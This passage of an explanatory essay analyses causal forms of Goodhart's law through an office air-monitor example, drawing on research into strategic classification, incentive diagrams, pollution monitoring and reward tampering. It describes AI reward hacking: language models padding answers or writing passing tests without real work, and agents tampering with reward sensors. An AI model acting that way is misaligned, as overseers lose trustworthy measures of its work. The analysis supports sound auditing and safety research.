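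### When the measurement is a cause of the target

If a measurement is a cause of its target, as the running hours of the room filters are, the auditor will always find a path to the measurement that avoids the target. The test then is whether changing the measurement also changes the target.

*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2020) illustrates this with a software company that favours job applicants who contribute to open-source projects. If skilled people simply contribute more, an applicant who contributes more to get hired doesn't become more skilled. If contributing builds skill, she becomes a better engineer. The company's past data might look the same in both cases.

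Miller and colleagues call a response "gaming" if it changes the prediction but not the true outcome, and "improvement" if it also makes the true outcome better. They prove that any procedure for designing prediction rules that lead people to improve must also solve a causal inference problem. An owner who wants the manager to clean the air therefore has to work out what causes what, however many figures they collect. They also show that a rule based only on an effect of the target can lead to improvement when improving is easier than gaming, so finding a bypass path isn't enough to predict what people will do.

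Researchers long suspected that amyloid beta plaques contribute to Alzheimer's disease, and developed drugs to remove them. As Mateusz notes, the plaques may be only a symptom, in which case removing them might not treat the disease.

Even if the measurement affects the target, the optimiser's action may also affect the target by another route. *Constructing Goodhart* uses the story of Soviet factories that were judged by the number of nails they made and so produced huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. In its simplified graph, the number, size and strength of the nails together determine their economic value. More nails are worth more if size and strength stay the same. But if a factory takes steel that would have made 1,000 good nails and makes 10,000 nails too small to use, the count rises tenfold while the value falls to nothing.

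The auditor can handle such cases by swapping M and T in the earlier equation. If every directed path from the actions to T runs through M, then P(T | do(M), do(action)) = P(T | do(M)). The value would then not depend on how the factory raised the count. Making the nails smaller breaks the condition, because size affects value by a path that doesn't go through the count.

With a measurement of this kind, then, the auditor looks for paths to the *target* that avoid the *measurement*. In a linear model:

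change in T = b × (change in M) + d

Here b is the effect of the measurement on the target, and d is the effect of the action on the target by all other routes. A large negative d can outweigh a positive b, which is one cause of what clinical researchers call the surrogate paradox. If there are no other routes, d is zero and the auditor only needs to estimate b. Even then, b may shrink as M grows, as the effect of money on happiness does.

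### The causal category of Goodhart's law

Garrabrant's causal failure occurs when somebody changes the measurement through a bypass path. In *Goodhart Taxonomy*, he tentatively gives the example of a person who avoids the doctor because people who hear no bad news about their health are usually healthy. Skipping an appointment prevents a diagnosis but doesn't make the person healthier. If a disease goes untreated as a result, skipping the appointment may later harm the person's health, and then it affects both the measurement and the target.

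Manheim and Garrabrant divide the category into three cases, according to which variable someone sets. They call the person who uses the metric the regulator.

In a *shared cause intervention*, the regulator sets a variable that affects both the metric and the goal. Suppose the owner's only monitor is in the hallway, and one ventilation system supplies both the hallway and the office. The manager improves the supply air. His action reaches the hallway monitor without passing through the office air, so the graph contains a bypass path, but the office air also improves. If this is the only thing he can change, and it affects both places in proportion, m is a multiple of t and the measurement isn't separable.

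Manheim and Garrabrant count this as a failure because it makes the metric less informative. Suppose the supply air varies with a standard deviation of 8, and the hallway and the office each add independent variation with a standard deviation of 1. The hallway reading and the office air then have a correlation of about 0.98. Once the manager holds the supply air constant, only the independent variation remains and the correlation drops to zero. The owner has cleaner air, but she can no longer use the hallway reading to tell good days in the office from bad ones.

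Their own example is a teacher who trains students in general test-taking skills, which makes scores on two tests less closely related than before. They stress that the overall outcome need not be worse, although taking further action based on the metric can be counterproductive.

An *intermediary intervention* sets a variable on the path from the goal to the metric. If the manager connected the monitor's inlet to a bottle of clean air, the reading would no longer depend on the room air. The inlet filter in the table is a milder version that subtracts a fixed amount, so the reading is lower but still rises and falls with the room air.

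*Metric manipulation* changes the metric directly and affects nothing else. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a teacher who changes students' grades without improving their learning. The manager could do the same by editing the log.

| Case | What somebody sets | Can M move without T? |
|---|---|---|
| Shared cause intervention | A cause of both M and T | No, if the action affects both in a fixed proportion and does nothing else |
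| Intermediary intervention | A variable between T and M | Yes |
| Metric manipulation | M itself | Yes |

In these cases, the regulator acts for himself. When somebody with different goals acts, Manheim and Garrabrant classify the failure as adversarial, even if the graph is identical. In the most common version, the "normal cobra effect", the regulator offers a reward based on the metric, and the agent finds and changes another cause of the metric that had been constant or unobserved. The manager's inlet filter fits this description, so it is a causal failure with an adversarial motive.

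von Gaudecker and Stenhammar, in *Proxy failure*, draw such a case from Hanoi in 1902. The government wanted fewer rats and paid people for each rat tail they delivered. In the first graph, citizens kill rats, which reduces the rat population and also provides tails. The final graph has an extra node, because citizens can cut off the rats' tails without killing them. That action produces tails and doesn't reduce the number of rats.

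Some failures look causal because somebody has drawn the wrong causal graph, even though nobody has intervened. Manheim and Garrabrant note that a regulator may overlook a shared cause, an intermediary or an additional cause. If the regulator only selects cases by the metric, these mistakes make regressional or extremal failure worse but don't produce causal failure. For example, an employer may think that passing a test makes people good at a job, when skill explains both. Selecting the applicants with the best scores still works if their skill varies. If they are all equally skilled, the employer is selecting for luck, because their scores differ only by chance.

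Sources disagree about whether causal failure requires a mistake. Mateusz traces every Goodhart problem to somebody misunderstanding how the intervention, target and measurement affect one another. Manheim and Garrabrant write that causal failure can occur without uncertainty or a misunderstanding of the relationships, because the action itself causes it. They give the example of a regulator who uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills, when the windmills change the wind.

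The disagreement is partly about whose understanding is at issue. Mateusz is thinking of someone who wants to improve the target and would have acted differently with a better graph. The office manager may understand the graph perfectly and choose the inlet filter for that reason, while the owner draws the wrong conclusion from the figure.

### Other causal accounts in machine learning

Research on AI systems has adopted the term "causal Goodhart" but changed its meaning somewhat. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) treats it as a generalisation of regressional failure. For example, if more informative answers tend to be both longer and better, a reward model may learn to give longer answers higher scores. Selecting answers by that score may then produce longer answers that are no better. According to the paper, this should look much like regressional failure in its experiments.

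This differs from Garrabrant's version, in which causal failure disappears under selection. The right description depends on where the extra length comes from. If the candidate answers differ in how informative they are, choosing longer ones will tend to pick better ones. If they are all equally informative, length is no guide to quality, and selecting for it resembles the employer's choice among equally skilled applicants. A language model that learns to pad its answers makes them longer without making them more informative, which is causal failure in Garrabrant's sense.

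*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) stays closer to the original. It defines causal failure as occurring when the proxy and the true objective share a common cause, but optimising the proxy doesn't change that cause. Its example is a language model that writes passing tests for its code without the development effort that usually goes with them. This definition leaves out Manheim and Garrabrant's shared cause intervention, where somebody does change the common cause.

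Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi (2025) conclude in *On the strength of goodhart's law* that a model that learns from causally related variables without taking their causal structure into account ends up with a proxy that is misaligned with the true goal. They distinguish three structures: the classic case of a confounding factor, a new structure they call "mirror confounding", and a cascading structure adapted from earlier work. Each contains a true goal, a proxy metric, the variables the model learns from, and any hidden variables.

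To use such a structure in an audit, the auditor has to add the optimiser's actions to it. If a confounder causes both the goal and the proxy, she looks for actions that affect the proxy without going through the confounder. In a cascade, each variable affects the next. If the cascade runs from the goal to the proxy, an action on a variable between them is an intermediary intervention. If it runs the other way, the proxy is a cause of the goal.

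### A path in the graph may carry no effect

If the graph is correct and has no directed path from an action to the measurement, the action can't affect the measurement, whatever the sizes and forms of the other effects. If there is a path, the action might affect it. *Front-door Reducibility* (2025) proves that when the third rule's condition on the graph fails, the rule's equation also fails in at least one model that fits the graph, though it may still hold in others.

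For example, the auditor may draw an arrow from the inlet filter to the air at the inlet, then discover that the filter is too coarse to catch the particles the monitor counts. Or an action may have two effects that cancel each other out. Opening a window beside the monitor might let in dust that raises the reading by 0.3 and a draught that lowers it by 0.3. The graph would contain two bypass paths, but the reading wouldn't change.

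In Mateusz's terms, the graph describes structure, while these examples depend on function. To use the test for linear models, the auditor has to know the graph's arrows and also find out how much each action changes the reading and the room.

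## Judging which of those paths an optimiser will use

A causal graph usually contains more bypass paths than anyone will use. The office manager could lower the monitor's figure by putting a filter at its inlet, bribing the technician who calibrates it, or rebuilding the ventilation so that the cleanest air in the building blows past it. Most managers would never do the last two. An optimiser is likely to use a bypass path if he gains from moving the measurement, one of his actions can affect the path, he can find that action, and it is easier than moving the target.

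The auditor can check these conditions for each path. When a path fails one, she should record why, because the reason may not last. For example, a key to the monitor's cabinet would give the manager access to a path he can't reach today.

### Gain and reach

To judge whether an optimiser gains from changing a variable, the auditor has to add the optimiser's goal to the graph. A causal influence diagram is a causal graph with two extra kinds of node. A decision node stands for the agent's choice, and the arrows into it come from whatever the agent can observe before choosing. A utility node stands for the quantity the agent tries to raise, and no arrows leave it. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) use these diagrams in *Agent Incentives* to work out which variables an agent has a reason to influence.

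One of their examples is a system that recommends posts to a user and is rewarded for clicks. Its designers want it to match posts to the user's interests without manipulating his opinions to make his clicks more predictable. The decision node is the choice of posts, which affects clicks both directly and through the user's opinions. Before choosing, the system observes a model of the user's original opinions.

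Suppose the best policy is to show political posts, and the user clicks on 16 of every 100. Now imagine that he sees the same posts but has the opinions he would have had after apolitical ones. If he then clicks on only 10, the other 6 clicks came from the change in his opinions. The system has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable X if, for every optimal policy, some alternative decision d gives

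E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U]

Here U is the utility, and X_d is the value X would take under d while everything else follows the optimal policy. Both averages are conditional on what the agent observed before deciding.

An auditor will seldom have such numbers, but Everitt and colleagues prove that she can rule out many variables using only the diagram's arrows. A diagram with a single decision admits an instrumental control incentive on X exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through X to the utility. Without such a path, the decision can't affect the utility through X. If the path exists, the incentive is present for at least some numbers that fit the diagram, though perhaps not for the real ones.

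In the recommender's diagram, the user's influenced opinions lie on such a path. His original opinions don't, because the posts can't change what he thought before he saw them. If the designers instead reward the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from his original opinions, the path through the influenced opinions disappears. Everitt and colleagues add that this works only if the predictions don't include the effect of earlier posts on the user's opinions.

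In the office, the decision node is the manager's choice of action and the utility node is his bonus, which rises as the monitor's figure falls. Directed paths run from his choice to his bonus through the room air, the air at the inlet and the figure. He may have an incentive to control any of the three, so the auditor still needs the path test to distinguish the target from the variables that let him bypass it.

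The manager's filters also use electricity. If nothing connects the electricity bill to his bonus, he has no instrumental control incentive on the bill, even if every optimal policy raises it. If the owner starts deducting the bill from his bonus, a new path runs from the filters through the bill to his bonus. This makes the room filters less attractive to him, since they use more power than a small filter at the inlet.

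The utility node should represent whatever the optimiser actually gains. A manager who gets no bonus has much the same incentive as one who does if the owner dismisses managers whose figures are high.

A variable has *value of control* if the agent would benefit from setting it, even if the agent cannot do so. The monitor's calibration has value of control for the manager even if only an outside technician can adjust it. The auditor should separately list the variables that the manager would benefit from setting but currently cannot, because each already has a path to the bonus and lacks only an arrow from one of the manager's actions. The calibration would gain that arrow if the manager later took over servicing the monitor.

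These results depend only on the arrows in the causal diagram, and Everitt and colleagues point out that the results don't show the relative strength of different incentives. To judge that, the auditor has to consider how easily the optimiser could find each path and how much effort or money it would take to use.

### Finding the path

Some optimisers, such as reinforcement learning algorithms, find a path by trying actions and gradually favouring those that bring more reward. In *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's Law and Reinforcement Learning*, Ashton (2021) tested how two of these algorithms perform when one of their actions alters a variable that predicts their reward.

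In Ashton's toy problem, a dog wants to go for a walk. High air pressure brings sunshine in the next period 90% of the time, and low pressure brings rain 90% of the time. The dog can't see the pressure, but a barometer in the house shows it correctly 90% of the time. The barometer has a button that sets the reading to high. In each period the dog can wait, press the button, go out with a coat or go out without one. A sunny walk without a coat earns 8 and a rainy walk with a coat earns 4. Either wrong choice of clothing earns −8, and each period indoors earns −1.

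After a genuine high reading, the chance of sunshine is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, so going out without a coat earns 0.82 × 8 − 0.18 × 8 = 5.12 on average. After the dog presses the button, the reading carries no information about the pressure, so the chance of sunshine is 50% and going out without a coat earns 0 on average.

Ashton trained each algorithm ten times. A2C, which learns only from the policy it is currently following, learned every time to wait for a genuine high reading, and earned 4.15 on average. DQN, which learns from a stored mixture of past experiences, learned every time to press the button when the reading was low and then go out without a coat. It earned 2.05, close to the calculated average of 2.06, because half the walks follow a genuine high reading and earn 5.12, and the other half earn −1. When Ashton let the dog see the pressure, DQN stopped pressing the button.

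In a second experiment, the pressure tended to stay the same from one period to the next, so the current weather also helped predict the next period's weather. All ten DQN runs still learned to press the button in some circumstances.

Ashton hypothesises that DQN's memory is the cause. It doesn't keep the dog's earlier actions, so walks that followed a genuine high reading get mixed with walks that followed a press of the button. Ashton adds that showing the algorithm its past observations and actions might solve the problem. A2C's success might also be an artefact of this environment.

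DQN gained nothing by pressing the button, since its reward came from the walk. It made the same mistake as an owner who thinks a lower figure means cleaner air. But if Ashton had rewarded the reading itself, pressing the button would have been the right thing to learn, and neither algorithm would have needed any knowledge of the weather to learn it. An optimiser that can try an action and detect an improvement in the measurement doesn't need a model of the causal graph.

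People can also learn about a path from somebody else. An owner can try to prevent this by keeping the evaluation secret, but Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, note that people generally don't regard secrecy as a robust solution, because an evaluation's decisions leak information about it. Secrecy also gives insiders an advantage over everyone else.

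### Finding a path nobody has tried

An agent that understands what causes its reward might work out a bypass path without trying it first. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that agents that keep performing well when their environment changes must have learned a good deal about causes. Performance is measured by *regret*, the gap between the average reward of the agent's policy and that of the best policy. If an agent has low regret under a large enough set of changes, one can reconstruct an approximate causal model of its environment from its choices. The reconstruction is exact if those choices are optimal.

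An agent's choices can reveal causes. Suppose an agent predicts each morning whether the office monitor's figure will be low or high, and earns a point when it is right. Somebody tells it that there is a filter at the inlet with probability q, and that otherwise the figure has been forced high. If the filter makes the figure low with probability p, the figure will be low with probability q × p, so the best prediction changes from "high" to "low" when q × p passes 0.5. If the agent's prediction changes at q = 0.625, p must be 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8. Anyone who watched its predictions could work out the effect of the filter without looking inside the agent. The proof uses many such switching points to recover the arrows and probabilities for all the variables that affect the reward.

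The result depends on several assumptions:

- The agent does well under a large set of changes, which covers every variable in the environment and random mixtures of changes.
- The agent knows which change has occurred. This makes its task easier, so the result also covers agents that do equally well without being told.
- The best decision depends on how the environment behaves. Otherwise the agent could always do the same thing and learn nothing.
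- The agent's decision doesn't affect its reward by changing the environment. This is true of someone who predicts the figure, but false of a manager who filters the air.

The result also has exceptions, but only for models with very finely tuned parameters. For example, a variable might change how widely the reward varies without changing its average.

The last assumption in the list matters most here, because driving a measurement means changing something in the environment. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to agents that change their environment, since the assumption mainly simplifies the proofs, but their paper doesn't prove it.

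If the result does extend, it applies to bypass paths too. When an agent's reward is M, every cause of M affects its reward, whether or not that cause lies on a path through the target. A sufficiently robust agent would therefore know roughly how the inlet filter works. Richens and Everitt also show that an agent with the right causal model can, without more data, find good policies for any reward that depends on the same variables. An agent that had learned about the office while cleaning the air could use the same knowledge to lower the figure without cleaning the air.

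An auditor shouldn't assume that a capable agent will miss a path just because nobody has shown it that path. But an agent that copes with only a few kinds of change may know only part of the causal graph, and even a nearly optimal agent may miss weak effects. An agent may also know about a path and have no reason to use it.

### What each path costs

Kleinberg and Raghavan model the choice between paths as an agent dividing a fixed amount of effort among several actions. The evaluator can't see the actions, only some features that depend on them, and scores the agent by those features. More effort on an action raises the features it contributes to, possibly with diminishing returns. The agent divides its effort to get the highest score.

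In their main example, a teacher grades a student on a test and on homework. Studying improves both results, cheating improves only the test, and copying answers improves only the homework. Let an hour of studying add 2 points to each result, and let an hour of cheating or copying add 3 points to one of them. With 6 hours to spend, the student's grade depends on how the teacher weights the two results:

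| Weight on test | Weight on homework | Grade from studying | Grade from cheating on the test | Grade from copying homework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 12 | 18 | 0 |
| 80% | 20% | 12 | 14.4 | 3.6 |
| 50% | 50% | 12 | 9 | 9 |

Each kind of dishonesty is the quickest way to raise one result, but studying raises both at once. The student therefore does best by studying if the teacher gives the test between a third and two thirds of the total weight.

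This doesn't work if cheating and copying are too productive. If an hour of either adds 5 points, the student can replace an hour of studying with 0.4 hours of each. Both results stay the same, and she has 0.2 hours left to raise them further. No choice of weights can then make her study. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that no other scoring rule can either, if it never penalises better results. They also prove that if any such rule can get the student to divide her effort in a certain way, a weighted sum can too.

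The same calculation shows how exposed the office monitor is. One unit of room filtering lowers the reading by 0.1, and the manager can get the same reduction from 0.1 units of inlet filtering. If the units cost the same, the bypass path costs a tenth as much. Suppose the owner adds a second monitor with its own inlet and judges the manager by the average. The manager then needs 0.2 units of filtering at one inlet to match one unit of room filtering, which still costs only a fifth as much. With ten monitors, the two methods cost the same.

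The model assumes that the evaluator knows how each action affects the features, and that the agent calculates perfectly. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) relaxes the second assumption by allowing agents who don't fully understand the causal graph or the rule that classifies them. Its agents also aim only to pass with reasonably high probability, whereas Kleinberg and Raghavan's always try to raise their scores. The office manager resembles the agents in the 2025 paper if the owner only checks whether the figure is below 25. He has no reason to lower it to 10, and he might spend money on a filter that turns out not to work.

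### Telling gaming from improvement

An auditor who knows how hard each action is also needs to know which actions change the target. Miller and colleagues treat this as a question about interventions, asking how the true outcome would have changed if the person had adapted in a given way. They define the improvement from a decision rule as the average true outcome after people respond to it, minus the average before. A rule leads to improvement if this difference is positive.

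Their theorem that designing such rules requires causal inference has a short proof. It assumes a procedure that either finds a rule that leads people to improve or correctly reports that none exists. Suppose an arrow of unknown direction connects two variables, A and B, and the procedure is applied to the problem of improving B when people can change only A. Some rule will work if A causes B, but none will if B causes A, because changing A would then leave B unchanged. The procedure's answer therefore gives the direction of the arrow, and repeating this for each connected pair gives the direction of every arrow in the graph. Observational data alone generally can't determine all these directions, so the procedure must use causal knowledge from another source.

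The proof assumes that for every arrow, some change to the cause raises the effect on average. Miller and colleagues give an example where this fails. If Y = εX, and ε is an independent random number that averages zero, X affects how widely Y varies but no choice of X raises Y's average. The theorem shows why people who design incentives without any causal reasoning are unlikely to succeed, but Miller and colleagues stress that it doesn't make the problem computationally hopeless.

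Costs matter here as well. In one of their examples, an employer scores people only by an effect of their skill. Let k be the increase in practice, which raises skill by the same amount, and s the increase in the score. Numbers that fit their model would be a benefit of s and a cost of:

½s² + 0.625k² − 0.5ks

The last term means that practising makes it easier to raise the score. Someone who only inflates the score does best at s = 1, for a net gain of 0.5. Someone who also practises does best at k = 0.5 and s = 1.25, for a net gain of 0.625, so the rule raises skill by 0.5. If the last term were + 0.5ks, because practice took time away from inflating the score, the graph would be the same, but people would practise less and their skill would fall by 0.5.

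*Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (2024) objects to sorting observed features into causal and non-causal ones. People often can't set a feature directly, so they change an unobserved variable that affects it, and that variable may or may not affect the outcome. A student's test score can rise because she studied or because she cheated, so it makes little sense to call the score causal or non-causal. The paper adds that causal models of strategic behaviour sometimes overstate how much control individuals have over their features.

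This is a good reason to start with the optimiser's actions, as the path test does. An auditor who drew separate nodes for studying and cheating would see that only studying has a path to learning. She may not be able to observe which the student chose, but she can still compare the effort and risk each involves.

### When the optimiser has other goals

Manheim and Garrabrant divide their adversarial category by whether the regulator has given the agent an incentive.

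In *adversarial misalignment*, the agent has a goal of its own and takes advantage of the way the regulator will choose. Manheim and Garrabrant connect this with Campbell's law and write:

M_R = G_R + X
M_A = G_A · X

The regulator has a goal, G_R, and a metric, M_R, which contains an error X. The agent has a goal, G_A. He sees which metric the regulator has chosen and then selects by his own metric, M_A.

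In the office example, suppose the owner will choose a room from a shortlist by its cleanliness score, where higher is better. The caretaker who writes the shortlist wants the owner to take a room near the canteen. Let G_A be 1 for near rooms and −1 for far ones, and let each monitor's error X be 1 or −1, equally often in both places. The caretaker shortlists only rooms where G_A · X = 1, which are the near rooms whose monitors read too high and the far rooms whose monitors read too low. The shortlist looks fair because about half the rooms on it are near the canteen. But if all the rooms are equally clean, every room with the top score is a near one.

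The caretaker hasn't touched a monitor or changed the air. Across all the rooms, his metric has no correlation with his goal, and the two line up only once the owner selects for high scores. (Manheim and Garrabrant claim this lack of correlation for a normally distributed X with any average, but in their model it holds only if X averages zero.)

In *cobra effects*, the regulator does offer an incentive. If the agent's original goal is G_A0, his goal afterwards is:

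G_AR = G_A0 + M_R

Let M_R be the fall in the monitor's reading, and suppose each unit of filtering takes the manager 0.2 in effort. Before the owner offers a bonus, he does best by doing nothing. With the bonus, lowering the reading by 15 at the inlet takes 15 units of filtering and gives him a bonus of 15 less 3 in effort, a net gain of 12. Lowering it by the same amount with the room filters takes 150 units and gives him 15 − 30 = −15, so he fits the inlet filter. If the owner locked the inlet and he had no other way to lower the reading without filtering the room, he would go back to doing nothing.

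This is the normal cobra effect. In the *non-causal* version, the formula is the same, but the agent only selects among existing cases. A manager who can choose which rooms to look after might pick those whose monitors already read low, and collect the bonus without changing the air in any room.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the adversarial category is too broad to be very useful. The other categories also have mostly statistical definitions, whereas this one refers to agents. That makes it hard to show that the categories don't overlap or that they cover everything.

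The post partly retreats from this. It accepts adversarial failure as a good category but suggests dividing it by how the agent's incentives are misspecified. The reward may have its maximum in the wrong place, or it may have the right maximum but create the wrong incentives on the way there. For example, if people who earn up to 50,000 pay 10% of their income in tax and people who earn more pay 15% of all of it, someone earning 50,000 would lose about 2,500 by earning one more unit. The agent may also be able to corrupt the information the principal receives, as when executives with bonuses for higher earnings inflate their company's accounts.

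Manheim replied that the original paper had already described the adversarial category as less clear than the others. He added that every failure with several agents can also happen with one, but that with several agents, misaligned goals or poor coordination cause it.

That reply supports keeping an agent's motive separate from the way the measurement then fails. An auditor can use the adversarial label mainly as a warning that somebody will search for paths, including ones nobody has used before. The objection is right that she can't predict from the label which path they will choose.

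### Gaming an evaluation and degrading it

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, distinguish two ways for an AI agent to game its evaluation. In what they call the Goodhart regime, the evaluation stays the same, and the agent moves effort from qualities it doesn't cover to qualities it does. In the Campbell regime, the agent also spends effort on making its work harder to evaluate. It doesn't alter the evaluator, but its outputs become so complex that the evaluator judges them less accurately. (This differs from Manheim and Garrabrant's Campbell case, where the agent selects by a metric of his own.)

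Wang and Huang prove results about the first regime. Their agent's behaviour depends partly on the evaluation and partly on what the designer wants, in proportions λ and 1 − λ. If two qualities matter equally and the evaluation covers only one, weighting it correctly, an agent with λ = 0.8 gives the covered quality a weight of 1 and the other a weight of 0.2. If each quality grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, this agent spends about 96% of its effort on the covered quality, even though it cares somewhat about the target. The designer would have wanted 50%, and loses about 17% of the achievable value.

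Their claims about the second regime are conjectures. The agent has a budget B and can spend part of it on reducing how much the evaluation covers. When B is small, the agent gains more from ordinary work than from weakening the evaluation. As B grows, further work brings smaller returns, and at some threshold the agent would begin to degrade the evaluation. They also conjecture that just above this threshold, a more capable agent may leave the designer worse off.

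Wang and Huang acknowledge that they haven't proved this. Their argument assumes that evaluations never cover more as agents become more capable, which they call plausible but not undeniable. The assumption might fail if more capable agents also explained their work more clearly. They also haven't shown in general that the net benefit of degrading the evaluation keeps rising with the budget, and without that there may be no single threshold. The distinction is still useful to an auditor, because an arrow she drew correctly last year may have weakened since the optimiser made the target harder to measure.

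### Air pollution on monitored and unmonitored days

In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) studied the ground monitors that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses to judge whether counties meet its Clean Air Act standards for particles in the air. Many of these monitors run only every sixth day, because running one daily costs nearly twice as much. The EPA publishes the dates a year in advance.

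To learn what happened on the other days, Zou used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 that measure how much airborne particles weaken sunlight in each 10-by-10-kilometre square at about 10:30 each morning. Zou compared monitored with unmonitored days around sites on the six-day schedule. Weekends can't explain a difference, because a six-day cycle moves through the days of the week, and the schedule is plausibly the only relevant thing that changes every six days.

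The satellite detected 1.6% less particle pollution on monitored days, about the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. Pollution didn't differ significantly among the five unmonitored days. Zou found no gap around sites that monitored every day, and the gap disappeared where a monitor that ran every sixth day had closed.

Other results fit the conditions for using a path:

- **Gain.** Counties that fail the standard face stricter permits for factories and may lose federal highway money. When a county's recent pollution was close to the limit, the gap was over 7%. When the same county had recently had clean air, it was almost zero.
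- **Reach.** Large gaps were more common in counties with many makers of wood products, a highly polluting industry that often runs below full capacity. Local governments can also issue public warnings that call on people to pollute less. In 346 cities and metropolitan areas, they were 10% more likely to do so on monitored days.
- **Finding the path.** The EPA had published the calendar.
- **Cost.** Cutting pollution on one day in six is cheaper than cutting it on all six. When monitors closed, pollution rose on the days that had been monitored, which suggests that polluters had been cutting back on those days and not moving their pollution to others.

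If pollution on the other five days stays the same, a cut of 1.6% on every sixth day lowers the average over all days by only about 0.3%. Anyone who took the monitored days as typical would think the improvement was six times as large as it is. This isn't a pure bypass, because the target also improves, but the cuts lower the measurement far more than they lower the average pollution people breathe.

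The study's satellite data can't show who reduced the pollution, and the warnings are only indirect evidence that local governments coordinated it. Zou concludes that these governments may have played a role. The satellite also measures the whole column of air once a day, whereas a ground monitor averages the air near the ground over 24 hours, so the two percentages needn't match exactly.

Local governments may also be able to choose when a monitor runs. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) tested whether monitors shut down when local governments had warned of bad air based on their own forecasts. Among more than 1,300 US monitors, they found clusters that showed this pattern in 14 metropolitan areas. The timing alone doesn't prove intent, since a heatwave could both worsen the air and damage equipment, but it gives an auditor a reason to check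 the missing hours as well as the recorded ones.

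## Checking the sensors

A path that avoids the target often runs through the equipment and records that produce the figure. When the office manager filters the air at the monitor's inlet, he makes a sensor-side intervention, which changes how the target is sensed, recorded or reported without changing the target itself. To check for such paths, the auditor has to consider each sensor's own state, find out who can change it, and decide how she would detect a change.

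### A sensor that the agent can change

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, model this for agents that choose actions to collect as much reward as possible. At each time step t the world is in some state S_t, which the reward function can't see directly. It receives an observation O_t, which depends on the state and on a sensor parameter Θ_t:

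O_t = O(S_t; Θ_t)

The sensor parameter Θ_t is whatever determines how the relevant parts of the state S_t appear in the observation O_t. In the office, S_t includes the air at the desks, O_t is the monitor's reading, and Θ_t includes the counter's calibration and whether there is a filter at the inlet. The agent's actions can change Θ_t, and the agent tampers with the input if it pushes Θ_t outside the range the designers intended. Some variation is harmless because the designers expected it, as when a robot turns its head and changes what its camera shows.

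Everitt and colleagues illustrate the model with a gridworld, a simple simulation in which an agent moves between squares. The agent can push rocks and diamonds, and its task is to bring diamonds to a goal area. It sees only four nearby squares, and the reward function counts the diamonds in its latest view of the goal area. Two special squares alter what the agent sees. Each visit to the first adds a fake diamond to one of the visible squares, like a picture taped to a camera lens, and each visit to the second adds a fake rock. The fakes stay in view wherever the agent goes, but if it tries to add a fifth, they all disappear.

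The agent gets the most reward by covering all four visible squares with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area. Suppose the goal area fills its whole view and the grid contains one real diamond. An agent that delivers the diamond gets a reward of 1 in each later step, while an agent with four pictures on its lens gets 4. If the delivery takes 3 steps and the tampering takes 12, the two plans compare like this:

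| Length of the task | Reward from delivering the diamond | Reward from tampering |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 7 | 0 |
| 15 steps | 12 | 12 |
| 20 steps | 17 | 32 |

Someone who tested the agent for only 10 steps would see it deliver the diamond, because tampering takes too long to pay off.

The intended path in the causal influence diagram is A_1 → S_2 → O_2 → R_2, where the agent's first action moves the diamond, which changes the observation and then the reward. The bypass path is A_1 → Θ_2 → O_2 → R_2, where the first action changes the sensor parameter. By the incentive criterion from the previous section, this second path means the agent may have a reason to influence the sensor. Both paths reach the reward through O_2, so the reward function can't distinguish them using the latest observation alone.

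### Input tampering and other gaming

Everitt and colleagues treat input tampering as one kind of gaming. An agent can also game a reward function without touching the sensors, by finding a state that the function rewards more than it should.

Suppose the owner cares only about the air during working hours but pays the manager according to the 24-hour average. The manager could run the room filters mainly at night. The monitor would still report the room air correctly every hour, so the fault would be in the owner's rule, and she could fix it by counting only working hours. A locked grille over the monitor's inlet would help only if he were filtering the air there, and in that case changing the rule would not help.

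An agent might also change the reward function itself, as the office manager could by altering the spreadsheet that turns figures into a bonus. The owner can check the spreadsheet by typing in figures and looking at the result. Everitt and colleagues point out that the link from the world to the reward function's input is harder to query, because that link's input is a state of the world. To test the monitor as thoroughly as the spreadsheet, the owner would have to fill the room with air at several known particle levels.

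Testing the instrument alone isn't enough, because the monitor still works normally with a filter at its inlet. Everitt and colleagues make the same point about an agent that puts a picture in front of a camera. The camera still works, so they define tampering by the relationship between the observation and the features of the world that matter for the task.

### When the agent needs the same sensor

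In the gridworld, the agent and the reward function share one observation. An agent that covers its view with pictures gets more reward but can no longer see where it is going. The diagram contains the path O_t → A_t → R_{t+1}, because what the agent sees affects what it does, which affects its later reward. This path gives the agent a reason to keep the observation accurate. If the observation affected reward only through the agent's own actions, the agent could gain from influencing the observation only by making it more informative.

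If the reward function has a separate sensor, the agent can corrupt that sensor without losing its own view of the environment. Everitt and colleagues conclude that this makes the overall incentive to tamper stronger.

In an earlier example, the manager gained 12 by lowering the figure at the inlet. Suppose he also uses the figure to decide when to replace the room filters, and would lose 5 through badly timed replacements if he couldn't trust it. Tampering would still gain him 7, so he would still do it. He would stop only if an accurate figure were worth more than 12 to him.

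Even that may not protect the sensor. If the inlet filter lowers every figure by the same known amount, the manager can add this amount back and lose no information. He could also buy a cheap monitor for his own use. An agent may need the sensor only for part of the task, too. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that discovers a bug in its GPS receiver which makes it appear to have arrived. The car stops driving, and after that it has no use for an accurate position. Sharing a sensor therefore helps only while the agent needs information that the tampering would destroy. (Everitt and colleagues also consider rewards based on the agent's history or beliefs, which are a way of removing its reason to tamper.)

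### Reported pollution in China before and after automation

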